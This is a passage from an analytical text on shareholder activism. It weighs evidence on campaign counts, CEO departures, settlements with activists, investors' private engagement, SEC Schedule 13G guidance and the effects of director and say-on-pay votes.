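If directors fear campaigns, some of the effect should appear at companies that never face one. Nickolay Gantchev, Oleg Gredil and Chotibhak Jotikasthira tested this in *Governance under the Gun* (2019). They estimated the threat to each company from past campaigns in its industry and from whether its directors also sat on the boards of former targets.

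Threatened companies behaved much like targets. They paid out more to shareholders, held less cash, cut capital spending and improved their return on assets. Their valuations rose, and activists became less likely to target them.

This is some of the most direct evidence in the field for anticipated reactions, since firms facing a stronger threat of intervention made changes that made it less likely. Comparing targets with their untargeted peers will therefore understate the effect of activism, because the peers have changed too.

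Competition could produce a similar pattern, since a target that cuts costs puts pressure on its rivals. Gantchev and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it didn't explain their results. But Hadiye Aslan and Praveen Kumar found in *The Product Market Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2016) that the average rival of a target lost value, so not every untargeted company benefits.

### The record to mid-2026

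Barclays' *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism*, by Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, counted 255 campaigns worldwide in 2025, breaking the 2018 record of 249. Of these, 141 were in the United States. A record 32 US CEOs resigned within a year of a campaign, up from 27 in 2024.

Barclays (2026) counted 136 campaigns in the first half of 2026, up from 130 a year earlier. The first quarter was slow, with 62 campaigns, so the second must have had 74. Barclays also counted nine CEO resignations in the first quarter that came within a year of a campaign. Ervine (2026) reports in *Shareholder Activism* that US campaigns rose from 60 to 68.

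Activists won fewer board seats despite running more campaigns. Barclays counted 71 seats in the half-year, down 17 percent. Alsheimer, Ho and Shim (2026), in *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint*, found that 84 US campaigns launched by June 1 had won seats at 15 companies, while 75 campaigns in the same months of 2025 had won them at 19. Measuring owners' influence by the number of campaigns would therefore show an increase even though activists won fewer seats.

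The counts also depend heavily on which companies they cover. Barclays generally leaves out companies worth less than $500 million. Bloomberg's *H1 2026 Global Activism Review* (2026) counts 390 campaigns for the same half-year, nearly three times Barclays' figure and down slightly from 391. *Wildest Campaigns of 2026* (Giblin, 2026), which uses a third dataset, describes activity as level with the year before.

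### How many of the 32 would have left anyway?

There were 32 CEO exits and 141 campaigns, a ratio of about 23 percent. Spencer Stuart counted 168 new CEOs in the S&P 1500 in 2025, or about 11 percent of the index's companies. Comparing these figures has several problems, so they don't show that a campaign doubles a CEO's risk of losing the job.

Activists choose companies that are doing badly, and these companies lose more CEOs even without an activist. Jenter and Lewellen's estimates, described earlier, give a rough idea of the size of this effect.

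| Companies | CEOs who leave, % |
|---|---|
| US campaigns in 2025 (32 exits ÷ 141 campaigns) | 22.7 |
| S&P 1500 in 2025 | 11.2 |
| Best-performing tenth, 1993–2011 | 7.7 |
| Worst-performing tenth, 1993–2011 | 18.7 |

At the S&P 1500 rate, 141 companies would lose 16 CEOs in a year. At the worst performers' rate of 18.7 percent, they would lose 26. If the targets' performance was typically between average and that of the worst performers, activists might have caused between 6 (32 − 26) and 16 (32 − 16) of the 32 exits. Jenter and Lewellen, adjusting for performance, found that CEO turnover rose by about 6 percentage points around campaigns, equivalent to 8 exits. The true number could be higher if activists pick companies whose boards are unusually protective of the CEO, since fewer of those CEOs would have left without a campaign.

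The 23 percent also isn't a proper rate, because some of the CEOs who resigned in 2025 were at companies targeted in 2024, and some companies targeted in late 2025 will lose their CEO in 2026. Several activists can also target the same company. In 2024, the 115 US campaigns involved only 96 companies.

Barclays offers a better measure in its 2024 review, which follows each year's targets for up to a year. About 24 percent of the companies targeted in 2023 lost their CEO within a year, as did 15 percent of those targeted in 2024. The second figure is too low because the data stop on December 31, 2024, when some campaigns were only weeks old. Barclays compares the two-year average of 20 percent with a usual rate of 12 percent in the S&P 500, but most US targets are worth less than $5 billion, far less than a typical S&P 500 company.

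Barclays counts a CEO's resignation whether or not the activist asked for it. Only 5 percent of campaigns worldwide in 2024 publicly demanded a change of management. Many activists press for one in private, but some of the CEOs who resigned would have retired that year anyway.

Cooley's *Shareholder Activism* reports that 18 percent of US campaigns in 2025 began after a change of CEO. Norwegian Cruise Line had already replaced its CEO when Elliott launched a campaign in 2026, and the company agreed to add five directors within little more than a month (Mantel and Reda 2026, in *Shareholder Activism*). Barclays' rule excludes exits that came before the campaign, but a study that counted every exit in the same year as a campaign would include them and wrongly treat the campaign as their cause.

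People who write about activism also make the mistake of attributing a CEO's exit to a campaign that began after it. Tonello and colleagues list Disney as a company that replaced its CEO, Bob Chapek, after criticism from the activist Nelson Peltz in 2023. Disney replaced Chapek in November 2022, before Peltz began his public fight for a board seat. Peltz had been pressing Disney in private, so he may have had some influence, but the public campaign can't have caused the exit.

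In 2025, the investment firm H Partners urged Harley-Davidson shareholders to withhold their votes from the CEO, Jochen Zeitz, and two other directors, but it lost. An adviser quoted in *Activism in 2025 and Beyond*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that the vote results forced Zeitz to resign. But *CEOs in the crosshairs as activism opens Pandora's box* (Neumann, 2026) reports that before the company won the vote, Zeitz had already said he would retire.

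The case of the railway company Norfolk Southern is harder to interpret. In May 2024 the activist Ancora won three board seats in a proxy contest, but the CEO, Alan Shaw, kept his job. The board dismissed him that September after an ethics investigation. His exit counts as one that followed a campaign, and the new directors may have made the board less forgiving. But the official reason for his dismissal was unrelated to Ancora's complaints about how he ran the railway.

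The evidence that an activist influenced a CEO's exit is stronger when the activist singles out the CEO and the exit follows quickly. In August 2025 Ancora told another railway company, CSX, to find a merger partner or replace its CEO, and the CEO left in September. Ancora claimed credit, though activists have an incentive to do so.

Tonello and colleagues found 127 campaigns between 2018 and October 2025 that explicitly sought to remove a CEO, and 48 of them (38 percent) led to a change. That percentage is high, but it is hard to compare with a yearly turnover rate because an exit can come long after the campaign. For example, they describe Jack Dorsey's resignation as CEO of Twitter in late 2021 as a sign of Elliott's lasting influence, although Elliott had settled with Twitter in March 2020. Nearly a fifth of CEOs would normally leave in the time between that settlement and Dorsey's resignation.

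Neumann reports that 823 CEOs left US companies in 2025 and that 6 percent of them left within a year of an activist demand, up from nearly 3 percent in 2023. Even if activists caused every one of these exits, that would be about 50 of the 823.

The share of S&P 500 CEO exits that followed an activist campaign tripled from 5 percent in 2020 to 15 percent in 2024. It probably fell in 2025, even though that was the record year. By Cooley's figures, only about five of the 32 CEOs led S&P 500 companies, or roughly 8 percent of the CEO changes Spencer Stuart counted in that index.

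### Do campaigns improve companies?

Critics such as Martin Lipton argue that activists raise the share price by making companies cut investment and pay out cash, and then sell before the damage shows. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) tested this on about 2,000 campaigns between 1994 and 2007. It followed the targets for five years and found no evidence that short-term gains harmed later performance, even in the kinds of campaign that critics object to most.

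That is a good answer to the claim that activism does long-term harm, but a weaker argument that activism helps, because companies often recover from poor performance without outside pressure. If a company normally earns a 10 percent return on assets and an activist arrives after a year at 5 percent, the figure might have risen back to 10 percent without the activist.

*Hedge Fund Activism And Long-Term Firm Value* therefore compared targets with companies that had performed just as poorly but that no activist had targeted, and found that the targets' value improved less. The paper also questions two assumptions behind the favourable view of activism: that low share prices mainly reflect bad management, and that boards are often too entrenched to fix it. If a price is low for some other reason, such as investors undervaluing a long research project, pressure to raise it quickly could do harm.

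Matching can also mislead, because activists may choose the poor performers whose problems won't fix themselves, and past results alone would not identify them. Some researchers have instead studied funds that already held a large passive stake and later switched to an activist filing. These funds had picked the stock before the switch, so picking alone shouldn't produce an improvement afterwards, yet the researchers found one. A fund could still time its switch to coincide with an expected recovery, but this finding is better evidence of an effect than the simple before-and-after comparison.

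deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, found that the positive long-term returns reported in earlier studies came from the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average. Returns for the rest were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

Suppose two of ten targets are worth $22 million each and gain 30 percent, while the other eight are worth $1 billion each and lose 1 percent. The average target gains 5.2 percent, but shareholders as a group lose about $67 million. When deHaan and colleagues weighted companies by value, they found no significant long-term effect.

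Gains may also fade after the activist leaves. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, cites McKinsey research on almost 170 campaigns. Among companies that had gained while the activist held its stake, about 40 percent had negative excess returns in the three years after it left, and only 23 percent still had positive ones. FCLTGlobal suggests that these companies met the activist's demands without fixing their underlying strategy. Some decline is likely in any group chosen because its shares had done well, particularly if activists sell when the price is high.

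Activist campaigns therefore probably do not harm the typical target in the long term. There is only weak evidence that they benefit the larger companies in the long term, and those companies are where shareholders have most of their money.

### Getting a new CEO and getting a better company

An activist can get everything it asked for and still leave shareholders worse off. In 2019 three funds, including Ancora and Legion Partners, forced Bed Bath & Beyond, a struggling retailer, to overhaul its board, and its CEO left. The new managers replaced many familiar products with the company's own brands and spent heavily on share buybacks. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, though it might also have failed under the old managers. The campaign would still count as a success in any dataset that recorded only whether activists obtained their demands.

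Activists can also redirect a company without removing anyone. In November 2024 Elliott disclosed that it owned roughly 3 percent of Honeywell, a stake worth about $5 billion, and urged the company to separate its aerospace and automation businesses. Within months Honeywell announced it would split up, and its CEO stayed. Counts of CEO exits omit this case, though it is at least as strong evidence of owner control as many of the 32 resignations.

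Share prices can also overstate how much activists improve companies. Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor found in *Investor Activism and Takeovers* (2009) that the high returns came mainly from targets that another company later bought. Targets that stayed independent had returns close to zero. For much of the period in which researchers credited activists with improving companies, investors may have been paying for the chance that the company would be sold.

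## Private records and surveys: settlements and influence without a vote

Activists in the United States get most of their board seats by agreement with the company, without a contested vote. Diligent Market Intelligence's *Shareholder Activism Annual Review 2026* (2026) counts a record 183 US seats in 2025, of which 89 percent came from settlements.

| Year | US seats won by settlement | US seats won by vote | Share from settlements, % |
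|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 113 | 20 | 85 |
| 2022 | 145 | 31 | 82 |
| 2023 | 147 | 15 | 91 |
| 2024 | 132 | 25 | 84 |
| 2025 | 163 | 20 | 89 |

Activists gained 17 percent more board seats in 2025 than in 2024, although a count of votes alone would show them doing 20 percent worse. The total was a record, but the share from settlements was higher in 2023. Asia was an exception to this pattern. Activists won 87 of their 95 seats there by vote in 2025, so counting only votes would miss only eight.

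Rossman and colleagues at Barclays counted 52 US settlements in 2025, also a record, and attribute the increase to settlements with no public agitation beforehand. Other shareholders may have first learned of those disputes when the companies announced the settlements.

Votes became rarer still in 2026. Governance Intelligence's *US activists overwhelmingly opted for settlements in 2026 proxy season, research shows* (2026) reports Diligent's finding that activists won 84 of 85 US board seats by settlement in the first half of the year. It also cites the advisory firm Anteris, which found that only six of 98 concluded campaigns went to a vote.

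### Why both sides settle

*Dancing with Activists* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2019) compares settlements between activists and companies to lawsuits that settle before trial. A contest costs both sides money, and directors also risk their reputations. If the two sides roughly agree on who would win, both can gain by settling.

Suppose winning some seats is worth $20 million to an activist, and the directors consider losing them equally bad. A contest would cost the activist $6 million and the directors $8 million, including the harm to their reputations. If both sides think the activist has a 50 percent chance of winning, the activist expects to make 0.5 × 20 − 6 = $4 million by fighting, and the directors expect to lose 0.5 × 20 + 8 = $18 million. Any deal worth between $4 million and $18 million to the activist is better for both sides than a contest.

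If the activist puts its chance of winning at 90 percent and the directors put it at 10 percent, the activist will want at least $12 million and the directors will offer at most $10 million, so they fight. If both sides put the chance at 20 percent, the activist would expect to lose $2 million by fighting, so the directors have no reason to offer anything. A settlement therefore depends on a believable threat of a vote, even though no vote takes place.

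The timing of settlements fits this account. As the annual meeting approaches, both sides hear from large investors, so their predictions should converge. Among settlements reached between the activist's first filing and the next annual meeting, 74 percent came in the last three months before the meeting.

Bebchuk and colleagues examined 3,012 hedge fund campaigns that began between 2000 and 2013. Of these, 399 ended in a settlement and 137 in a contested vote. The share that settled rose from 3 percent of campaigns begun in 2000 to 21 percent of those begun in 2013, while the share that went to a vote rose only from 3 to 6 percent. Over the whole period, 82 percent of campaigns ended in neither a settlement nor a vote. Some of those activists gave up, and others probably got part of what they wanted informally.

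Activists with larger stakes were more likely to get a settlement. The odds of a settlement were less than half as high at companies with several classes of shares, which often give insiders extra votes. Both findings suggest that boards settle when they think they could lose. The evidence that directors settle to protect their reputations is weaker. The odds of a settlement rather than a vote were 2.9 times as high when the board's chair was up for election, but whether the CEO was up for election made no difference.

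### What the agreements contain

US companies must disclose the terms of a settlement with an activist. Almost every agreement includes a standstill, in which the activist promises not to campaign against the company for a set period, and often not to buy more shares. Many also restrict what the activist can say in public or require new directors to keep boardroom information confidential.

The restaurant chain Chipotle reached a fairly typical agreement with the activist Bill Ackman in December 2016. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Hedge Fund Activists Influence Target Firms*, Ackman agreed not to comment publicly on the company and to own no more than 12.9 percent of it for two years. Chipotle added four directors to its eight-member board, two of them affiliated with Ackman.

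Activists usually want board seats to bring about other changes, such as a new CEO or the sale of a division. But Bebchuk and colleagues found that few settlement agreements promise these changes.

| Term | Share of 399 settlements, % |
|---|---|
| New directors | 84 |
| Departure of existing directors | 38 |
| CEO's departure | 5.3 |
| New or larger share buyback | 5.3 |
| Sale or merger of the company | 2.5 |

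The paper explains why both sides might prefer to leave such promises out of a settlement. A court can enforce a promise to dismiss a CEO, but it can't easily judge whether the board has kept a promise to hire a good successor. A published promise would also humiliate the CEO and make the directors look as if they had surrendered. The activist may also be wrong about what the company needs, so it helps if new directors see the company's private information before anyone decides.

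Existing directors seem to get the same chance to leave quietly. The average board grew from 8.3 to 9.1 members around a settlement and then shrank back, as directors continued to leave at an unusually high rate for about two years.

### CEO exits after a settlement

In 2013 the hedge fund Third Point called for the removal of William Ruprecht, CEO of the auction house Sotheby's. They settled in May 2014, the day before shareholders were due to vote. Third Point got three board seats, and Ruprecht kept his job. Six months later, Sotheby's announced that he was stepping down "by mutual agreement", and its lead independent director praised his dedication. A researcher would conclude from the settlement alone that Third Point had failed to remove him, and might code his exit as voluntary from the announcement alone.

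Many other CEOs left after settlements that didn't mention them. Bebchuk and colleagues found that about 12 percent of CEOs left each year before a settlement and 28 percent in the year after one. The rate fell back to 14 percent by the third year. At similar companies that no activist had targeted, the rate was 11 percent.

Poor performance alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 28 percent, which is well above Jenter and Lewellen's 18.7 percent for the worst performers. But a board that already intends to replace its CEO has less reason to fight an activist, so some of these CEOs would have left without a settlement. CEO turnover rose by a similar amount after contests that went to a vote.

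After settlements, however, CEO departures also became much more closely linked to poor share returns, which didn't happen after contested votes. This suggests that the new boards were judging CEOs by their results, not just removing them to satisfy the activist.

### Do other shareholders lose out?

An activist and a board negotiate a settlement without the other shareholders. The fund managers State Street and BlackRock have both objected that other investors have no say in choosing the directors that settlements put on boards. A board might also settle at other shareholders' expense, for example by buying the activist's shares at an inflated price, a practice called greenmail.

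Bebchuk and colleagues found little sign of either problem. At later annual meetings, new directors affiliated with the activist received 1.7 percentage points more support than directors who had served since before the campaign, and independent directors whom the activist favoured received 3.8 points more. Companies bought back the activist's shares after only 19 of the 399 settlements, mostly at the market price, though the researchers couldn't determine the price in every case.

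Share prices also rose 1.2 percent more than the market in the five days around a settlement, which suggests that investors did not see the typical settlement as a deal made at their expense. Some of the rise may have been relief that an expensive fight was over. The largest gains, about 8 percentage points above those for other settlements, came when the agreement called for selling or merging all or part of the company. The evidence on profits is weaker, since return on assets improved relative to similar companies only in the first year after a settlement.

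These tests make it unlikely that activists usually use settlements to take money from other shareholders, but they don't cover every possible harm. Bebchuk and colleagues did not test whether information leaks out after settlements, though they mention a 2018 study of that question by John Coffee and others.

The objection about who chooses the directors is harder to dismiss. Shareholders can vote on the new directors at a later meeting, but by then the choice is usually whether to keep someone already on the board. The existing directors also benefit, because most keep their seats and the standstill protects them from another campaign while it lasts. In the quiet settlements that produced the 2025 record, other shareholders had no public campaign to support or oppose. A negotiated seat is good evidence that one investor could influence the board, but weaker evidence that shareholders in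 general could.

### What two investors' private files show

Settlements become public when they are signed, but much of what large investors ask for is never made public, and only a few researchers have seen the correspondence.

Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998), in *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, read the letters between TIAA-CREF, a large pension fund for American teachers and academics, and 45 companies it contacted about governance between 1992 and 1996. The fund reached an agreement more than 95 percent of the time, and in more than 70 percent of cases shareholders never voted on its proposal. The researchers independently confirmed that at least 87 percent of the companies then took steps to comply.

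That is a very high success rate, but an investor that asks for modest changes will get more of what it asks for. A CEO usually gives up much less by changing a governance policy than by selling a division or leaving the job.

*Returns to Shareholder Activism* (Becht, Franks and colleagues, 2008) studies much more ambitious demands, using letters, memos, minutes and recordings of telephone calls that the Hermes UK Focus Fund gave the researchers. The fund, run by a fund management firm that the British Telecom pension scheme owned, bought shares in underperforming companies to change them. Between 1998 and 2004 it invested in 41 companies and pressed 30 of them for changes.

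The table shows some of its aims. Some figures include halves because the researchers gave half a point for a partial success, or for a board change that was mainly a means to another goal.

| Aim | Times sought | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sell divisions outside the main business | 28 | 15.5 (55%) |
| Replace the chairman | 18.5 | More than 75% |
| Pay more cash to shareholders | 17 | 11 (65%) |
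| Replace the CEO | 14.5 | More than 80% |
| Stop acquisitions outside the main business | 10 | More than 90% |

The fund did nearly all of this in private. It met each target's executives about ten times on average and contacted other institutional investors in more than 80 percent of cases. It asked shareholders to vote against management at only two annual meetings and started only two press campaigns. A study using only public information would have missed at least 12 of the 30 cases. Stakes that became public did so, on average, more than a year after the fund started buying.

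British law made private pressure effective. Holders of 10 percent of a company's votes can call a special meeting at any time, and a simple majority of the votes cast there can remove any director. In 1997 Hermes and another large shareholder called such a meeting at a struggling Brazilian investment trust, where 97 percent of the votes cast were for dismissing the entire board. Later boards knew Hermes could do the same to them if they refused to talk, so it rarely had to. US shareholders often have no such right, so the Hermes results may not carry over to American companies.

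It is also hard to tell which changes the Hermes fund caused. The researchers credited the fund with a change only if it had listed that change as an aim before investing and had raised it privately with the managers. But at the healthcare company Smith & Nephew, the new CEO's restructuring plan already broadly matched the fund's. The sale of the company's unwanted divisions could still count as a success for the fund, although the CEO might have sold them anyway.

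The figures for CEOs are more convincing. About 12 CEOs left (more than 80 percent of 14.5), or 40 percent of those at the 30 companies. Becht and colleagues compare this with a turnover rate of 11 percent at other poorly performing British companies. If the 11 percent is a yearly rate, the comparison overstates the difference, because the fund typically held its shares for about two years, and about 21 percent of CEOs at the other companies would have left in that time. Even so, CEOs left the fund's targets at nearly twice that rate.

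Hermes gave the researchers access only in 2004, when it knew its returns had been good. A fund that companies had ignored for six years would have had less reason to share its records, so the average activist probably does worse. Hermes also had the right to comment on drafts, and its staff supplied some of the data from memory.

### What investors report in surveys

A survey can cover many more investors than a study of one fund's files. McCahery and colleagues surveyed 143 institutions and found that most had held private talks with managers and 53 percent had voted against management. Public action was far less common. Only 16 percent had submitted a shareholder proposal in the previous five years, and 13 percent had publicly criticised a company.

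Forty-nine percent of respondents had also sold shares because they were unhappy with a company's performance, and 39 percent because they were unhappy with its governance. They usually tried to change the company first, so a sale for these reasons often means that private pressure has failed, but it looks the same in trading records as a sale made to raise cash. Forty-two percent believed that the threat of selling disciplines company managers, although fund managers may overestimate how much companies fear losing them as shareholders.

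Investors who held shares for more than two years used more ways of influencing companies than shorter-term investors did. McCombs School of Business' *The Threat of Exit* reports that almost 90 percent of respondents named poor governance, excessive pay and poor strategy as reasons to intervene.

These percentages are not intervention rates. An investor that met one CEO in five years counts the same as one that met 500, and the survey doesn't record what the companies did afterwards. Only 24 percent of respondents were from the United States.

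### New limits on private talks

In February 2025 the SEC's staff made this kind of private pressure riskier for large US investors. Owners of more than 5 percent of a company can file the much shorter Schedule 13G instead of Schedule 13D only if they don't hold the shares with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control. This matters a great deal to index fund managers, who own stakes that large in very many companies.

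JD Supra's *Making Sure Newly Cautious Shareholders Get the Information They Want* explains that, under the earlier guidance, investors could generally discuss executive pay, social issues and most governance topics with managers and still use the short form. The staff withdrew that guidance on February 11, 2025. Under the new test, described in Schulte Roth & Zabel's *New Schedule 13D/G C&DIs Published by SEC Staff Regarding Shareholder Engagement* (2025), investors can still explain their views and how these could affect their votes, but those who press managers to adopt specific measures may be "influencing" control.

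Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026) reports that investors pulled back at first, then adapted by sending agendas in advance and opening meetings with disclaimers about their purpose. JD Supra warned companies that some investors might stop suggesting topics, so managers should not wait for them to raise a problem.

On September 2, 2026, the staff published three clarifications. Debevoise's *SEC Provides Additional Clarification Around Schedule 13G Eligibility for Shareholder Engagements* (2026) reports that one of them lets an investor ask a company to explain something in its public filings without losing the short form. But the 2025 test still applies. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement* (2026) notes that an investor can still lose the short form if a permitted conversation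 turns into pressure, and advises investors to update the precautions they adopted in 2025 rather than drop them.

The guidance may also have affected settlements. Boards and activists predict votes partly by talking to large investors, and Diligent reports that advisers to both sides found these investors reluctant to share their views. If predictions are less certain, the two sides should take longer to agree. The average time to reach a US settlement rose from 16.6 days in the first half of 2025 to 36 days in the first half of 2026, according to Governance Intelligence. But the guidance was already in force for most of the earlier period, so it can't be the whole explanation.

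## Voting data: say on pay and votes withheld from directors

Private pressure leaves few records, but almost every listed US company holds a shareholder vote each year and publishes the result. Votes also measure how discontented shareholders are, because opposition to a director can range from 1 to 99 percent, while a CEO either keeps the job or loses it.

The vote doesn't always decide whether a director stays on the board. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2016), in *The Power of Shareholder Votes*, quote a 2013 *New York Times* report on two cases. At HP, every director won a majority, but two resigned and a third stepped down as chairman. At Cablevision, a cable company that the Dolan family controlled, three directors lost their elections in both 2010 and 2012 but stayed on the board.

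### Legal force

The Delaware Code makes plurality voting the default for electing directors, so the candidates with the most votes win. If a board nominates nine people for nine seats and nobody runs against them, one vote each is enough to elect them, however many votes shareholders withhold.

A company can instead adopt majority voting, under which a candidate needs more votes for than against. Even then, a sitting director who loses isn't automatically removed. Many companies therefore require a losing director to offer to resign, but the board can usually refuse the offer. But if shareholders pass a bylaw that sets the voting standard, the board can't repeal it.

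Rourke, Wenger and Wendt (2026), in *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board*, count 1,882 US companies that use plurality voting in uncontested elections. That is nearly half of the companies covered by their employer, Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that sells voting recommendations to investors. Only 22 of the 1,882 are in the S&P 500.

Congress introduced say on pay in 2010. The U.S. Code's *§ 78n–1. Shareholder approval of executive compensation* requires a vote at least once every three years, and most companies hold one annually. Under the same section, the vote doesn't bind the company, overrule the board or change the directors' legal duties.

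### Why 70 percent is a warning

Directors of Russell 3000 companies get about 95 percent of the vote on average. A director who gets 70 percent has legally won easily, but has faced about six times the usual opposition.

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest proxy adviser, formally expects a board to respond if support in a pay vote falls below 70 percent, as Mondaq's *Seasons Greetings from ISS and Glass Lewis* explains. If the board does nothing, ISS may recommend voting against members of its pay committee the next year. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, also put companies with 70 to 90 percent support on a "watch list" and advise them to contact their largest shareholders before the next vote.

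The same percentage of support for a pay plan can mean different things at different companies, depending on how many votes insiders hold. If insiders hold half the votes and all support the plan, 75 percent total support means that half of the outside shareholders' votes went against it. *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* (Maister and Sparling, 2026) covers the 36 S&P 500 companies whose pay plans ISS opposed in 2026. Support averaged about 81 percent at the 12 companies with controlling or concentrated owners and 56.9 percent at the other 24.

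### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table combines figures from Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, *Director Elections* (2026), Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), Rourke and colleagues, and Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*. Most of the counts cover January to June, when most companies hold their annual meetings.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Russell 3000** | | |
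| Average support for pay plans, % | 91.1 | 92 |
| Pay plans that failed | 25 (1.1%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Average support for directors, % | 95 | 95 |
| Directors with less than 70% support | 261 | 255 |
| Directors with less than 50% support | 57 | 50 |
| **All US companies Glass Lewis covers** | | |
| Directors with less than 50% support | 72 | 63 |
| Losing directors who left the board | 7 | 4 |
| Losing directors whose resignation the board rejected | 6 | 11 |

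About 4 percent of pay plans in 2026 passed with between 50 and 70 percent support. Counting only failed votes would miss more than four-fifths of the companies whose plans received less than 70 percent support.

Glass Lewis counted 28 losing directors in the Russell 3000 in 2026, while Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted 50. Both sources show a decline from 2025, but comparing one source's 2025 figure with the other's 2026 figure could give a misleading trend.

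Glass Lewis followed 22,635 director elections in 2025, and directors lost about one in 300. Of the 72 directors who lost, seven had left, and 59 had neither left nor had a resignation rejected. An earlier count in *Proxy Season Global Briefing* (Soro, Gibb and colleagues, 2025) found that nine had left, but most stayed on either count. The 2026 figure dates from August, so more may have left since. *Investors see red as boards cling to 'zombie' directors* (Rogerson, 2024) found 147 directors who remained on US boards after losing at least one vote between July 2020 and June 2024.

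In 2025, 35 of the 48 companies where directors lost a vote had plurality voting and no resignation policy. By Glass Lewis's figures, directors lost a vote at about 1.9 percent of companies with plurality voting and 0.7 percent of the rest. Shareholders may be angrier at companies where their votes count for less. But a director who expects to lose under majority voting has more reason to step down before the election, and a count of lost votes would not include that departure.

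### What happens to directors

Cai, Garner and Walkling (2009), in *Electing Directors*, found that even poorly performing directors typically received over 90 percent of the vote. Lower support had little effect on who sat on the board, but it was associated with lower CEO pay relative to what the company's characteristics would predict, and with a higher chance that the company would remove its CEO, poison pill or staggered board.

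Aggarwal and colleagues did find an effect on directors' jobs. They used 59,568 elections of outside directors between 2003 and 2010, more than four times as many as in Cai and colleagues' main sample. Of the directors who faced less than 30 percent opposition, 1.93 percent left before the end of the company's fiscal year. The rate was 3.11 percent for directors who faced more opposition, and 5.79 percent for those among them who didn't sit on the audit, pay or nominating committee.

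The higher rate amounts to only about 24 extra departures in eight years, because just 2,041 directors faced opposition of 30 percent or more. Seven of the 72 directors who lost their votes in 2025 departed, which is well above the normal rate, even though nine in ten kept their seats.

The short follow-up period makes the effect look smaller than it is. For example, all seven directors of the jewellery company Zale who stood for re-election in December 2009 faced a lot of opposition. Only the two who had left by the end of the fiscal year in July 2010 counted as departures, although three more resigned over the next seven months.

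Directors of a troubled company might lose shareholder votes and also leave, even if the votes didn't cause them to leave. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore compared directors of the same company in the same year, and found that those who faced more opposition were still more likely to leave. The link was not statistically significant at companies with staggered boards, where a director's next election is further off. Directors who stayed after heavy opposition tended to lose committee posts and later held fewer seats at other companies.

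Who casts the vote also seems to matter. *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* (Heath, Huang and Shu, 2025) examines mutual funds' votes in uncontested US director elections from 2007 to 2020. Directors were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be on the board three years later when an actively managed fund opposed them, and 1.1 points less likely when an index fund did, although the two kinds of fund held similar stakes on average. The gap persisted between active and index funds run by the same company.

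Their explanation is that active funds, unlike index funds, can sell their shares. The gap was larger where the shares were easy to sell and where executives' pay depended more on the share price. Active funds were also more likely to sell after opposing a director than after supporting one. This fits McCahery and colleagues' survey, in which many investors thought the threat of selling their shares disciplined managers. 20 percent opposition may therefore put less pressure on a board today than when index funds owned less of the market.

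Boards that were better protected from shareholders responded less to votes from both kinds of fund, so votes against directors are least effective at the companies where owners probably need them most.

### Using a vote to change something else

Shareholders often oppose a director to object to a decision or policy. Rourke and colleagues list the most common reasons that directors lost in 2025 as a lack of women on the board (18 percent), a poor response to earlier opposition (15 percent), and poor attendance and too many other commitments (13 percent each). In *Voting Rationales*, Michaely, Rubio and Yi (2023) studied institutional investors' explanations of their votes and found that the main reasons for opposing directors were a lack of independence and a lack of diversity.

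Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2015), in *Understanding Director Elections*, collected the reasons behind proxy advisers' recommendations for 23,844 elections at S&P 500 companies between 2003 and 2010, then checked whether each company fixed the problem the advisers had raised. According to the published version, *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections*, directors rarely left after a high vote against them, but companies often dealt with the complaint. Shareholders can therefore get what they wanted from a protest vote even if the director stays in office, and counting departures would record that vote as a failure.

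An organised campaign to withhold votes has stronger effects than an ordinary protest vote. *Do Boards Pay Attention when Institutional Investor Activists ‘Just Vote No’?* (Woidtke, 2008) summarises Woidtke's research with Diane Del Guercio and Laura Seery on 112 campaigns between 1990 and 2003. In each, an institutional investor, usually a public pension fund, publicly urged other shareholders to withhold their votes from one or more directors. In the following year, 25 percent of the targeted companies forced out their CEO, compared with 7.5 percent of companies with similar sales and performance.

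That is about 28 forced exits, or 20 more than at the comparison companies' rate. Where the campaign was about performance or strategy, 31 percent of companies forced out the CEO, and half of the rest made other strategic changes. Operating performance also improved.

The difference could be inflated, as in other research on activists and dismissals. The pension funds may have chosen companies whose boards were already losing patience with the CEO, and a public campaign may make reporters more likely to call an exit forced. The difference is probably too large for either to explain all of it, but the figures shouldn't be applied to an ordinary vote with 30 percent opposition and no campaign.

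### What pay votes change

Britain introduced an annual advisory vote on pay in 2002, eight years before the United States. Fabrizio Ferri and David Maber studied the results in *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (2013). Companies where many shareholders voted against the pay report often dropped terms that critics called rewards for failure, such as generous severance contracts. CEO pay also became more sensitive to poor performance, but Ferri and Maber found no clear change in its overall level.

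Every listed British company came under the rule at about the same time, so other changes in those years could have affected pay too. Those changes less easily explain the link between opposition and dropped contract terms. Average pay alone would have suggested that the votes had no effect.

Before say on pay became compulsory in the United States, some shareholders proposed that their companies adopt it. In *Say Pays!* (2016), Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe estimated the effects of pay votes by comparing companies where these proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, a method called regression discontinuity design.

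Companies where 80 percent of votes favour a say-on-pay proposal probably differ in many ways from those where 20 percent do; their shareholders may be angrier, for example, or their managers worse. But a company where the proposal gets 50.5 percent should be much like one where it gets 49.5 percent, since a few investors could have reversed the result. If companies on either side of such a close vote then develop differently, the likely cause is that the proposal passed in some and failed in others. Passing didn't oblige a company to adopt say on pay, but it made adoption more likely.

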